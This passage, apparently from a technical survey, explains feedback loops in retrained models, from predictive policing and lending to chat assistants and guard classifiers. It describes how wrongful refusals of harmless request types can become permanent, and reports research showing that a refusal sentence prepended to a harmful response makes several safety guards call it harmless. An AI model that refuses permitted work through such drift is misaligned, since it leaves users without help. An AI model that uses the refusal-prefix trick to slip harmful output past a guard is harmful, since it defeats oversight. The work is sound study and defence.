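If *b* is above 1, predictions grow without limit. With α = 0.1 and *b* = 1.5, the prediction for the same video goes from 3 to 5.3, then to 8.75. The penalty δ stops this growth if it is above *b* − 1. Developers normally use such a penalty, known as *regularisation*, to keep a model from fitting noise, but here it damps the feedback. With δ = 1, predictions settle at 0.2 × *f\**, and their distance from that value shrinks by a quarter each round. The video that deserves 8 minutes gets a prediction of 1.6, and one that deserves 4 gets 0.8, so the model ranks them correctly but predicts too few minutes.

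The alternative is *normalisation*, which rescales the whole set of predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This keeps their proportions, which converge to those of the stable signal however large *b* is, unless the first model was exactly the reverse of the signal. Convergence slows as the model's influence grows. Each round multiplies Hardt's measure of the remaining error by at most *b*/(α + *b*), which is about 0.94 in this example.

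Recovering the order is enough for ranking videos but would not be for a guard model that blocks everything with a predicted risk above 0.8, because that decision depends on the actual number.

Even the order can be wrong if the model influences some cases more than others. Hardt's formula then has a separate *b* for each case. With α = 0.1 and no penalty, a video that deserves 8 minutes and has *b* = 0.5 settles at 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 minutes. One that deserves only 4 minutes but has *b* = 0.9 settles at 0.4/0.1 = 4 minutes, so it ranks above the better video. Retraining still converges, but the resulting ranking favours videos that are easier to promote.

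The result also assumes that deployment never removes a kind of case from the data. The derivation finds the best prediction for each video separately, so it doesn't matter whether the platform shows a video a million times or a hundred. But if the platform stops showing it, there is no watch time to average, and retraining can't use the video's quality to correct the next prediction. An assistant can cause the same gap by driving away everyone who asks a certain kind of question, and a firm refusal that also hides the labels makes the problem worse.

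Finally, α must be above zero. If developers treat the assistant's logged refusals as the correct replies, then α = 0 and *b* = 1, and each model reproduces the one before it.

### Mixing fresh and model-generated text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models, which learn the probability of each possible next word in a given context. Let *P\** be the probabilities in fresh, high-quality text and *P*ₜ those of the current model. If a share λ of the next training set is synthetic, meaning that the current model wrote it, and the rest is fresh, an ideal learner reproduces the mixture:

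*P*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)*P\** + λ*P*ₜ.

Subtracting *P\** from both sides shows that each round multiplies the error by λ, so λ*ᵗ* of the original error remains after *t* rounds. If half the text is synthetic, about 0.1% of the error remains after ten rounds. If 90% is synthetic, 35% remains. At 99%, the error takes 69 rounds to halve, but it still goes to zero.

The share of fresh data can shrink from round to round and the error will still eventually disappear, provided the shares add up to infinity, which is Hardt's condition. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and half of the original error remains forever.

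These calculations assume that developers discard the old training set each round. If they keep it, old synthetic text dilutes whatever they add later. Suppose each round adds *r* units of fresh text and *g* units of synthetic text, so that the fresh share of each addition is *r*/(*r* + *g*). The error after *t* rounds is then roughly proportional to *t* to the power −*r*/(*r* + *g*). With a fresh share of one half, halving the error takes four times as many rounds. With a fresh share of 10%, it takes about a thousand times as many, whereas a developer who discarded old data would need only seven more rounds.

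Keeping old data slows recovery when the original pool was bad, but developers still have reason to keep a good one. If the original pool consisted of good human text, the error starts at zero and adding the model's own text leaves it there.

Hardt's ideal learner has unlimited data, so when it trains only on its own output (λ = 1), it never changes. Real training sets are finite, so a phrase that appears once in 10,000 replies has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. If it is absent, a successor that matched the sample exactly would never produce it, and neither would any later model trained only on that successor's output. Researchers call this kind of degeneration *model collapse*. Fresh text prevents it by putting rare material back. Most developers also select which outputs to train on, which changes the mixture in other ways.

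In this theory, text is "fresh" only if it is *reference data*, meaning that its content does not depend on the deployed model. New messages from users who have learned how to phrase things for the assistant are not fresh in this sense.

### Guarantees that allow any influence

Farina and Perdomo's *Stability of Online Algorithms* drops all limits on how people respond to a model. It uses *regret*, the difference between a learner's total loss over *T* rounds and the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A learner has "no regret" if this difference, divided by *T*, shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. When the loss is convex, many standard methods achieve this, including some forms of gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps.

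Farina and Perdomo prove that if such a learner deploys *T* models in turn, choosing among them at random for each new case is stable to within the learner's regret divided by *T*. This means that no single model would have had an average loss lower by more than that amount on the data this random choice produces. Randomising matters because a single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally intractable once εβ/γ is well above 1.

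In the example where retraining alternated between 0 and 1, suppose the developer trains on all the data so far instead of only the latest round. The successive models are then 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, and they approach 1/2. The mixture of these models is very nearly stable, although no single model is. Its average loss approaches 1/4, the lowest possible here, while the alternating models had a loss of 1 every time.

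The guarantee also holds when the data depend on every model deployed so far. This matters for chat assistants because people who learned to avoid a word with one model may keep avoiding it with the next.

For a general convex loss, the guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of deployments, *T*, so making it ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method needs roughly *d* × log(1/η) deployments, where *d* is the number of parameters and η is the permitted distance from stability. With ten parameters and η = 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, compared with about a million under the earlier guarantee, ignoring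 constants and smaller factors. They also prove that no method can do much better when η is small.

A company adjusting a few settings of a guard model might manage 70 deployments, but the new method is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters. A language model's loss is also non-convex, and the same paper gives an example of a non-convex loss for which no mixture is close to stable. So none of these theorems guarantees that retraining a large language model on its own users' data will converge.

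### How a stable model can be a poor one

Farina and Perdomo argue that their results explain why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops, by which they mean loops where a developer keeps refitting because the data collected under each model make a different model look better. Critics of feedback loops often worry instead that retraining will entrench or amplify a harmful bias, which even a perfectly stable model can have.

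Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available. In one version, θ lies between −1 and 1, deploying θ makes every data point *z* equal to 0.75θ, and the loss is −θ*z* + θ²/2. The first term favours a θ that lines up with the data, and the second penalises large values of θ. Retraining treats the last *z* as fixed, so each new θ is 0.75 times the previous one. Starting from 1, θ goes to 0.75, then 0.56, and so on towards 0, the only stable point. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Each round of retraining therefore makes the deployed model worse, even though εβ/γ is 0.75 and the convergence theorem applies.

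Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the model's influence on the data is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss. Miller and colleagues argue that in many settings the bound on this distance is too loose to be informative.

A developer is unlikely to notice the problem from the logs. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produced, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every alternative model would perform on the data that alternative would produce.

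In the earlier example, 40 of the 200 requests that contain the word "poison" would lead to harmful answers and 160 would not. We still assume that reviewers label them all. If the assistant answers every request, it makes 40 errors, while refusing them all would make 160, so retraining leaves it answering. If it instead refuses them all, and 150 of the honest users stop sending such requests before the next training run, the new data contain 10 harmless "poison" requests and 40 harmful ones. Refusing then makes 10 errors and answering would make 40, so retraining leaves it refusing. Both policies are therefore stable, and retraining keeps whichever one the company started with.

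Refusing even looks better by the count of errors, with 10 against 40. That comparison is reasonable if the 150 users reworded their questions and got good answers, apart from the trouble the refusals caused them. But if they gave up on the assistant, the count of 10 leaves out 150 people who went without help.

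## Theory and simulation of both effects together

Predictive policing is an early example of a model repeatedly retrained on labels that its own decisions had selected. Police record crime where they patrol, and a forecasting program sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime. Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) examined this process using data on drug offences in Oakland, California. Police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although a health survey suggested rates of drug use were fairly even across the city.

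The researchers ran these records through a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. It would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. They then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The predicted crime became increasingly concentrated in the places already targeted. Such a loop can start even with representative records. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a follow-up to the Oakland study, explains that these records would become unrepresentative once the program directed patrols.

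### Patrols as draws from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B, whose true crime rates stay constant. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. A ball drawn at random each day determines which district the officer visits, and then goes back into the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

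If the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. One of two identical districts could therefore end up with 90% of the recorded crime.

If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, patrols eventually go only to B, with probability 1. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52% of them. However, patrols concentrate entirely on B only in the very long run. In a large urn, the number of A's balls grows only 10/11 as fast, in percentage terms, as the number of B's, so B's count must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of A's balls to B's halves.

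The feedback loop runs faster when crime rates differ more between districts or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, giving each record a 1% chance of expiring each day. During the 1,000 simulated days, the busier district came to receive almost all the patrols, although it had 56.7% of the crime.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where the officer is sent. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier district a share of about 60%. This assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which forecasts based on victims' reports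 missed crime in districts where fewer victims reported it.

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some discovered crimes before the program receives them. They drop a larger share of the records from districts that were more likely to be patrolled. Suppose the officer visits A on 90 days and B on 10, and finds a crime on half the visits to each. This produces 45 records from A and 5 from B. Keeping 10% of A's records and 90% of B's leaves an average of 4.5 from each, which correctly reflects that crime is found at the same rate in both.

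This is a form of inverse-propensity weighting that discards records instead of reweighting them. It therefore needs overlap, meaning that B must still receive some patrols, and in this example it discards 41 of the 50 records. In year-long simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts were noisy but fluctuated around the right division of patrols. The correction also assumes that the crime officers find reflects the true crime rate in the district they visit.

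Evidence from real patrols is more limited. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a Los Angeles trial that randomly assigned either an algorithm or a human analyst to draw each day's patrol map. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of day. But the algorithm used reported burglaries and car crime instead of arrests, and comparing days within the same areas could not show whether bias built up over time.

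Simpler methods can produce the loop too, including hot-spots policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. In Semsar and colleagues' 300-day simulation of Baltimore, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average than hot-spots policing, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and its records.

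### Training on accepted cases only

In the urn model, crime stays the same while the records change. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) also lets the population respond to the deployed model. A lender deploys a model, applicants respond, and the lender sees everyone's features. It accepts applicants whose scores reach a threshold and learns only for them whether they repay. It then retrains the model and repeats the process.

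Their first result shows that retraining can fail even when applicants don't respond at all. There are two kinds of applicant. The feature *x* is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%, and all of them would repay. The model gives the probability of repayment as

σ(θ*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)),

where θ can be anything from 0 to some limit *B*. The lender accepts an applicant if θ*x* is at least 0. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.

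If the lender could see every label, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of the loss is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since θ can't be negative, σ(θ) is at least 0.5 and the slope is always positive. The best available model is therefore θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone.

The lender rejects everyone with *x* = −1 under any model with θ above 0, so its labelled data contain only applicants with *x* = 1, all of whom repay. The loss on these applicants is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining moves θ in one step to *B*, the allowed value farthest from the right model.

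With *B* = 3, the retrained model predicts a 95% chance of repayment for accepted applicants and a 5% chance for rejected ones. Its average loss over the whole population is 2.75, compared with 0.69 for the right model. The lender can check only the loss on accepted applicants, which is 0.05.

The example depends on a very restrictive model. Its single parameter cannot be negative, so the model cannot predict that everyone repays, and raising the forecast for one group lowers it for the other. A more flexible model could fit the accepted applicants without lowering its forecast for the rest, but it would still have no data showing that the rejected applicants repay.

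This result differs from the more optimistic theory of Hardt, which assumes that deployment never removes a kind of case from the data. Under the lender's threshold, applicants with *x* = −1 still apply, but none of them appear in the labelled data, so overlap fails there even though it holds in the population.

Even with overlap restored, this restrictive model would need weighted training data. Suppose the lender also accepted a random 1% of applicants with *x* = −1. The labelled data would contain about 11 times as many cases with *x* = 1 as with *x* = −1, and ordinary training would give θ ≈ 2.4. Counting each case with *x* = −1 100 times would bring θ back to 0. Hardt's predictor would not need these weights, because it can fit each value of *x* separately.

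### Planning for the worst label

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender has, to limit what their missing labels could be.

First, the lender sets a lower bound *l*(*x*) and an upper bound *u*(*x*) on the probability of repayment. It could always use 0 and 1, but it can set tighter bounds if similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, meaning that the probability changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between applicants' features. If people with a credit score of 60 repay 70% of the time and *L* is 0.02 per point, people with a score of 50 must repay between 50% and 90% of the time. The lender repeats this comparison with every kind of applicant that any earlier model accepted, and keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

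The next step is to replace the unknown loss on each rejected applicant with a worst-case loss. If *p* is the true probability of repayment, the expected loss is

ℓ₀ + *p*(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀),

where ℓ₁ is the loss if the applicant repays and ℓ₀ the loss if not. This is a straight line in *p*, so its highest value must be at *l* or *u*. To avoid a sharp corner where the worst case switches from one end to the other, the researchers use a smooth upper bound:

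ℓ₀ + log(e^(*l*(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(*u*(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀))).

For the applicant with a chance between 50% and 90%, this loss is lowest when the model predicts about 67%, slightly below the middle of the range. If the bounds are 0% and 100%, it is lowest at a prediction of 50%. The model therefore becomes less confident about people it has little data on, whereas accept-only training let it become more confident that they would default.

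The lender then adds the worst-case losses on rejected applicants to the ordinary losses on accepted ones, trains on the total, and deploys the result. For a logistic model, one such update differs from an update with every label by at most

(*R*/γ) × (share rejected) × (average width of the bounds among those rejected).

Here *R* is the largest size of an applicant's feature vector and γ is the least curvature of the loss. The discrepancies can add up over rounds, but they also shrink if retraining with full labels would converge. If that retraining multiplies distances by at most η = εβ/γ < 1, and κ is the largest discrepancy in one update, then

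distance from the stable model after *t* rounds ≤ η*ᵗ* × distance at the start + κ(1 − η*ᵗ*)/(1 − η).

In the long run, the robust method stays within κ/(1 − η) of the model that full labels would have produced. This distance is twice κ if η is 0.5 and ten times κ if η is 0.9. The method may keep moving within that distance, so the bound does not prove that it converges.

### The simulated lender

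Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated applicants a round for 400 rounds, and repeated the simulation with ten random seeds. Credit scores and repayment rates came from American lending data. After each deployment, credit scores rose for people more likely than not to repay and fell for the others. These changes were larger for people the model rated highly. A penalty discouraged differences in average model scores between Black and white applicants.

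The robust method had a loss close to that of retraining with every label and stayed closest to the stable model, ending at a distance of 0.212. Its bounds for rejected applicants narrowed to an average width of about 0.08. Training only on accepted applicants ended farther from the stable model. Combining the labels from the last three rounds made almost no difference, because labels were missing for much the same people in each round.

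A *doubly robust* estimator performed worst. It predicts each missing label, then corrects the predictions with inverse-propensity weighting, which requires overlap. A threshold rules out that overlap. The estimator diverged when the researchers substituted the model's predicted probability of repayment for the propensity.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) came closer. In Chang and Wiens's version, each rejected applicant gets a pseudo-label equal to the model's predicted probability, the model is retrained on real and pseudo-labels together, and the process repeats. An extra loss term uses the estimated chance of being tested (here, of being accepted) to keep the predictions consistent with the recorded labels. When the simulated population responded more strongly, EM matched the loss of full-label training even though it was farther from the stable model, so distance in parameters is an imperfect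 guide to how well a model works. The setting was not ideal for EM, because group membership affected the label even when the other features were known, and EM assumes that it does not.

The formal guarantee probably explains little of the robust method's good performance. The loss's minimum curvature, γ, came from a penalty with a weight of only 0.01, so *R*/γ was at least 50 and the bound on each update was loose. Such a small γ probably also made εβ/γ greater than 1, in which case the convergence theorem would not apply to the simulation.

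A more practical difficulty is finding *L*, because accepted cases alone can't show how quickly repayment rates change among people whom the lender always rejects. The main experiment gave the method the correct value, 0.15. Changing it by up to 50% in either direction left the loss at 0.336 and the distance between 0.159 and 0.282. Setting *L* too low reduced the distance, although the true probability may then fall outside the bounds. Estimating *L* from 2,000 applicants gave 0.287. Using that value raised the loss by only 0.001 and the distance to 0.363, but the lender had to accept those applicants at random to get the estimate.

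Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees ignore sampling error, that a stable model can be far from optimal, and that a threshold can break the convergence theorem's condition on sensitivity. A chat company would also have the problem of defining distance between requests. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, so a value of *L* that allowed for such pairs could leave the bounds almost as wide as 0 to 1.

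The choice of performance measure can also hide the problem. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), one measure compares how often two groups' good applicants are accepted. If the rate is calculated only among accepted applicants, it is 100% for both groups, so the measured gap is always zero. Filling in the missing labels with predictions helps only if the predictions are accurate. Otherwise, a training algorithm can shrink the measured gap by exploiting errors in the predicted labels while the real gap remains.

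### How harmless variation becomes permanent refusal

A constructed example shows how the same process could affect an assistant. The assistant receives many types of request, and a fixed 10% of answers to each type are harmful. The developer wants to refuse only types for which at least 25% of answers are harmful, so the assistant should answer every type.

Each round, reviewers correctly label 20 fresh answers of every type that the assistant still answers. If five or more of the 20 are harmful, the next model refuses that type for good. The chance of this in any one round is

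1 − Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.1*ᵏ* × 0.9²⁰⁻*ᵏ* ≈ 4.3%,

where the sum runs over *k* from 0 to 4 and C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of 20. After ten rounds, the assistant refuses 1 − 0.957¹⁰, or about 36%, of all types. After 16 rounds it refuses more than half, though neither the users nor their requests have changed.

If reviewers could label answers to every type in every round, about 4.3% of types would still cross the refusal threshold each time. But most of them would be answered again a round later, when their next 20 labels looked normal, so the errors accumulate only because refused types get no new labels.

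These refusals would look justified in the log. The refused types had an average harm rate of 27% in their last labelled round, because the developer refused each type when its labels looked bad. The rate stays at 10% among the types that the assistant still answers.

The assistant corrects mistaken answers quickly, because answering produces labels that reveal the mistake, while a mistaken refusal produces none. Suppose one type of request is harmful 40% of the time and the assistant wrongly answers it. There is a 95% chance that the next 20 labels lead to a refusal, and a 99.7% chance that the assistant refuses it within two rounds.

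Psychologists call this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that it doesn't require complete avoidance. In one example, outcomes average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each learner starts with two observations. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise takes only one. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 0.17 as the new observations dilute it, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. The mean of all learners' final averages is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero. The bias fades as observations accumulate, so an assistant that merely answers a suspect type less often should eventually recover from underrating it, but more slowly than from overrating it.

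Randomness helps only if it applies to the refused cases. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers an AI system whose fast component scores possible actions and blocks those below a threshold. Choosing more randomly among the actions that pass leaves the blocked actions with a propensity of zero. Similarly, varying an assistant's wording won't produce answers to requests that a guard model has blocked.

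### Keeping old labels and counting refusals

The developer in the constructed example could instead judge each type on all its labels so far, refusing it once at least 25% of them are harmful. It would still refuse 4.3% of types in the first round. In later rounds, an unlucky batch of 20 labels is averaged with the earlier ones, so the developer would have refused only about 4.5% of types after ten rounds, compared with 36% when it judged each batch separately.

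Pooling prevents most later mistakes, but it doesn't reverse the early ones. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) prove in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that a learner can remain wrong indefinitely even if it starts with a random sample and keeps every label. In their example, one kind of case makes up a tenth of the population, and the other cases provide no information about it. If its true value is only slightly above the cut-off for acceptance, the first estimate has a fixed chance of falling below the cut-off. If it does, the learner never accepts another such case, and its total loss grows in proportion to time.

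Old labels also become misleading if users change. Suppose a type has been harmful 10% of the time for nine rounds and then the rate rises to 40%. A developer using only fresh labels would probably refuse it after one round, but one using pooled labels would typically take nine, because the new labels have to outweigh 180 old ones. Performative feedback therefore gives developers a reason to discard old data, even though selective labelling gives them a reason to keep it.

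The worst option is to count each refusal as a harmful label. For example, if the assistant starts refusing a type of request after five harmful labels out of 20, and 20 more requests arrive in each of the next nine rounds, the record will show 185 harmful labels out of 200. The developer might then let the assistant answer that type again and use the pooled record to decide when to lift the refusal rule. At the true rate of 10%, the recorded rate would take more than 45 rounds of 20 answers to fall below 25%, whereas one round would normally be enough without the false labels.

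False labels can affect other types too, because a model applies what it learns to similar requests. Suppose two of the 20 labels used to judge one type come from a similar type that the assistant already refuses, and both count as harmful. Then only three of the remaining 18 need to be harmful for the assistant to refuse this type too, which raises the chance of refusal from 4.3% to 27% a round. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports this kind of spillover in real language models. Training them on harmful prompts paired with refusals made them much safer, but they also refused more than 20% of prompts that only looked harmful.

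The example so far assumes that users don't react to refusals. If honest users give up after a wrongful refusal, as in the "poison" example, the harmful share of the remaining requests rises. Losing 70 of every 90 honest users would raise that share from 10% to 33%, above the developer's limit of 25%. Even a perfect review of the current requests would then justify a refusal that began as a sampling error.

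## Audits of the data used to train safety classifiers and refusals

The examples so far rely on the assumption that training data lack certain kinds of cases. Researchers can check this assumption in public datasets, and in 2026 two teams published detailed audits, one of data for guard models and one of data for refusal training. Some of these datasets are several years old, but developers still use them. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains guards on three of them: Aegis2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat.

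### Chats that a moderation tool sorted first

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of messages that users sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna in spring 2023. The researchers wanted to label the messages by hand, but only about 7% of those in a trial were toxic. To save work, they ran the first 7,599 messages through Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity. They labelled the 4,668 messages (61%) that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading them, and read the other 2,931.

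The filtered messages stayed in the dataset without a human judgement. In the trial, the filter would have missed one of 48 toxic messages. Because the sample was so small, the true miss rate could be as high as 11% (the top of a 95% confidence interval). If 7% of the 7,599 messages were toxic, about 10 to 60 toxic messages may be mislabelled, which is a small number compared with the 4,668 messages that people did not have to label.

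However, the mistakes are probably concentrated in messages that hide their purpose. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective recognised 2.7% of toxic messages and 1.2% of jailbreaks (messages designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules). The filter used a much lower threshold and caught far more, but well-disguised requests are still the most likely to score below it. Lin and colleagues also calculated accuracy only on messages that people had labelled, so a guard's score does not fall when it repeats the filter's mistakes.

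WildGuardMix relies on a moderation tool more directly. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) took 1,888 prompts from real conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. OpenAI's moderation tool labelled half of them harmful and half benign. On ToxicChat, 84% of that tool's flags were correct, but it found only 12% of the toxic messages. If those rates held here, and 7% of messages were toxic, about 60 of the 944 prompts labelled benign would be toxic and about 150 of the 944 labelled harmful would not. This is a rough estimate, since the two datasets define harm differently.

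Prompts from real users make up only 2% of WildGuardMix's training data, but leaving them out lowered the resulting guard's F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100) on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. The guard evidently learns things from real prompts that it does not learn from invented ones, so errors in the real prompts' labels may matter more than their number suggests.

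The same moderation tool also influenced the invented prompts. Rao and colleagues used it to find potentially harmful messages in the two collections, had GPT-4 extract the jailbreak tactics from them, and combined those tactics to write new adversarial prompts. A tactic that always hid the harm from the tool could not be collected this way, although it would be the most useful kind for training a new guard.

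### Refusals that are always harmless

Each response in WildGuardMix has one label for whether it refuses and another for whether it is harmful. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) counts how often each combination of these labels occurs among responses to harmful prompts. It does the same for GR-Train, a set of 127,000 examples with written reasoning, built to train guard models that reason before giving a verdict (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *GuardReasoner*).

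| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refuses, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labelled unharmful, as are all but 0.6% of those in GR-Train. A guard could therefore label every refusal harmless and every other response harmful, without considering the content, and still be right about 89% of these WildGuardMix examples and 93% of those from GR-Train. Overlap fails for responses that refuse in words but do harm anyway, which are the examples that would expose this shortcut.

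Feng and colleagues link the gap to a common way of building such datasets, in which safety-trained models write the harmless responses and models without safety training write the harmful ones. Rao and colleagues describe a different procedure for WildGuardMix. They sent each prompt to the same group of models, some with safety training and some without, with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. They then used GPT-4 to label the results and moved any response that didn't match its instruction.

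The zero may be due more to a definition. Under Rao and colleagues' guidelines, a response that first refuses and then complies counts as compliance. A reply that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions therefore belongs in the row for harmful compliance, and some of the 8,341 responses there may be of this kind. Feng and colleagues counted labels, so their table can't show how many harmful responses contain refusal language. Their experiments suggest that there were too few such responses to train a guard model to ignore that language.

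### Testing guards with a misplaced refusal

To test whether guards had learned the shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to responses known to be harmful and changed nothing else. They tried three refusals, and three control sentences that were not refusals. A guard failed on a response if it recognised the original as harmful but called at least one of the three altered versions harmless. The table gives the share of 282 harmful responses from WildGuardMix's test set on which each guard failed when the added sentence came first.

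| Guard | Training data | Refusal added | Control added |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2.0 with added reasoning | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
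| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |

Without the inserted refusals, WildGuard recognised only 67% of the harmful responses, so inserting them reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Its failure rate was higher, at 55%, on test data from Aegis2.0. The problem also occurred when the refusal appeared later in the response.

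Five of the nine guards also report whether a response refuses, which makes it possible to check whether they classified the altered responses as real refusals. In 62% of the cases where an inserted refusal changed WildGuard's verdict on harm, its verdict on refusal changed too. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was only 19%. An inserted refusal can therefore change a guard's verdict on harm even when the guard still classifies the response as compliant.

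### Did the training data cause it?

The harmful content was identical in every version of a response, and the control sentences had much less effect on the most vulnerable guards. This is good evidence that the refusal itself changes their verdicts. It is weaker evidence that their training data caused this, because the guards also differ in other ways.

They started from different models, for one thing. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) lists Mistral 7B as the basis of WildGuard and two Llama models as the basis of GuardReasoner. Size matters too. The two GuardReasoner models learned from the same data, but the smaller one failed more often, and the gap between the two Llama Guard models is wider still. Reasoning is a less likely explanation, since there are reasoning guards in both the vulnerable group and the Aegis2.0 group. (For the latter, *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes having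 the model DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning after seeing the correct labels.)

The contrast with Aegis2.0 is also harder to interpret than it looks. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh and Varshney, 2025) describes a dataset of 34,248 examples labelled by people and a "jury" of language models. Feng and colleagues draw attention to 5,200 safe responses that another model wrote for it, many of which offer different help, explain the danger or change the subject instead of simply refusing. But WildGuardMix lacks harmful responses that do refuse, and Feng and colleagues don't report how many of those Aegis2.0 contains.

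The additions could still help by making the shortcut less accurate. If WildGuardMix gained 5,200 safe responses to harmful prompts, none of them outright refusals, the rule "harmless if it refuses, otherwise harmful" would be right 72% of the time instead of 89%. A guard trained on the data would then have more accuracy to gain from using the rest of the response.

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same data with and without the missing combination. *Efficient Safety Guardrails* trains copies of a single Llama model on three different datasets, so this experiment is feasible. Until someone runs it, we can say only that the failures match the pattern we would expect from the training data.

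### Removing the shortcut without retraining

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair seven of the guards, leaving out the two from the Aegis2.0 group because they had little to repair. They looked for the attention heads and neurons in each guard that produce the shortcut, using up to 300 cases in which a refusal had changed a correct verdict. Their method learns a switch for each head and neuron that assigns it to one of two groups. The first group has to reproduce the guard's correct behaviour, including on ordinary refusals and compliant answers. The second has to reproduce the mistaken verdicts, and a penalty keeps it small. They then permanently disabled the second group.

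In WildGuard, the repair removed 8.6% of the parts and cut the failure rate from 37.7% to 2.9%. Across the seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average F1 for detecting harm in unaltered responses barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0. The repair also worked on a dataset not used to develop it, and when the refusal appeared elsewhere in the response. GuardReasoner 1B improved least and still had a failure rate of 11.7%.

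The researchers tested the repair with the same three refusals they had used to find the faulty parts. Other wordings also caused errors in the original guards, and it is not yet known whether the repair covers them. Even so, the repair works on a guard already in service and took only a few hours on one graphics processor. It doesn't correct the dataset, so the next guard trained on that data could learn the shortcut again.

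### Prompts that disappear before training

Developers also use guards to choose training data, so a guard's verdicts affect what another model learns. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used WildGuard to choose data for teaching the language model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics.

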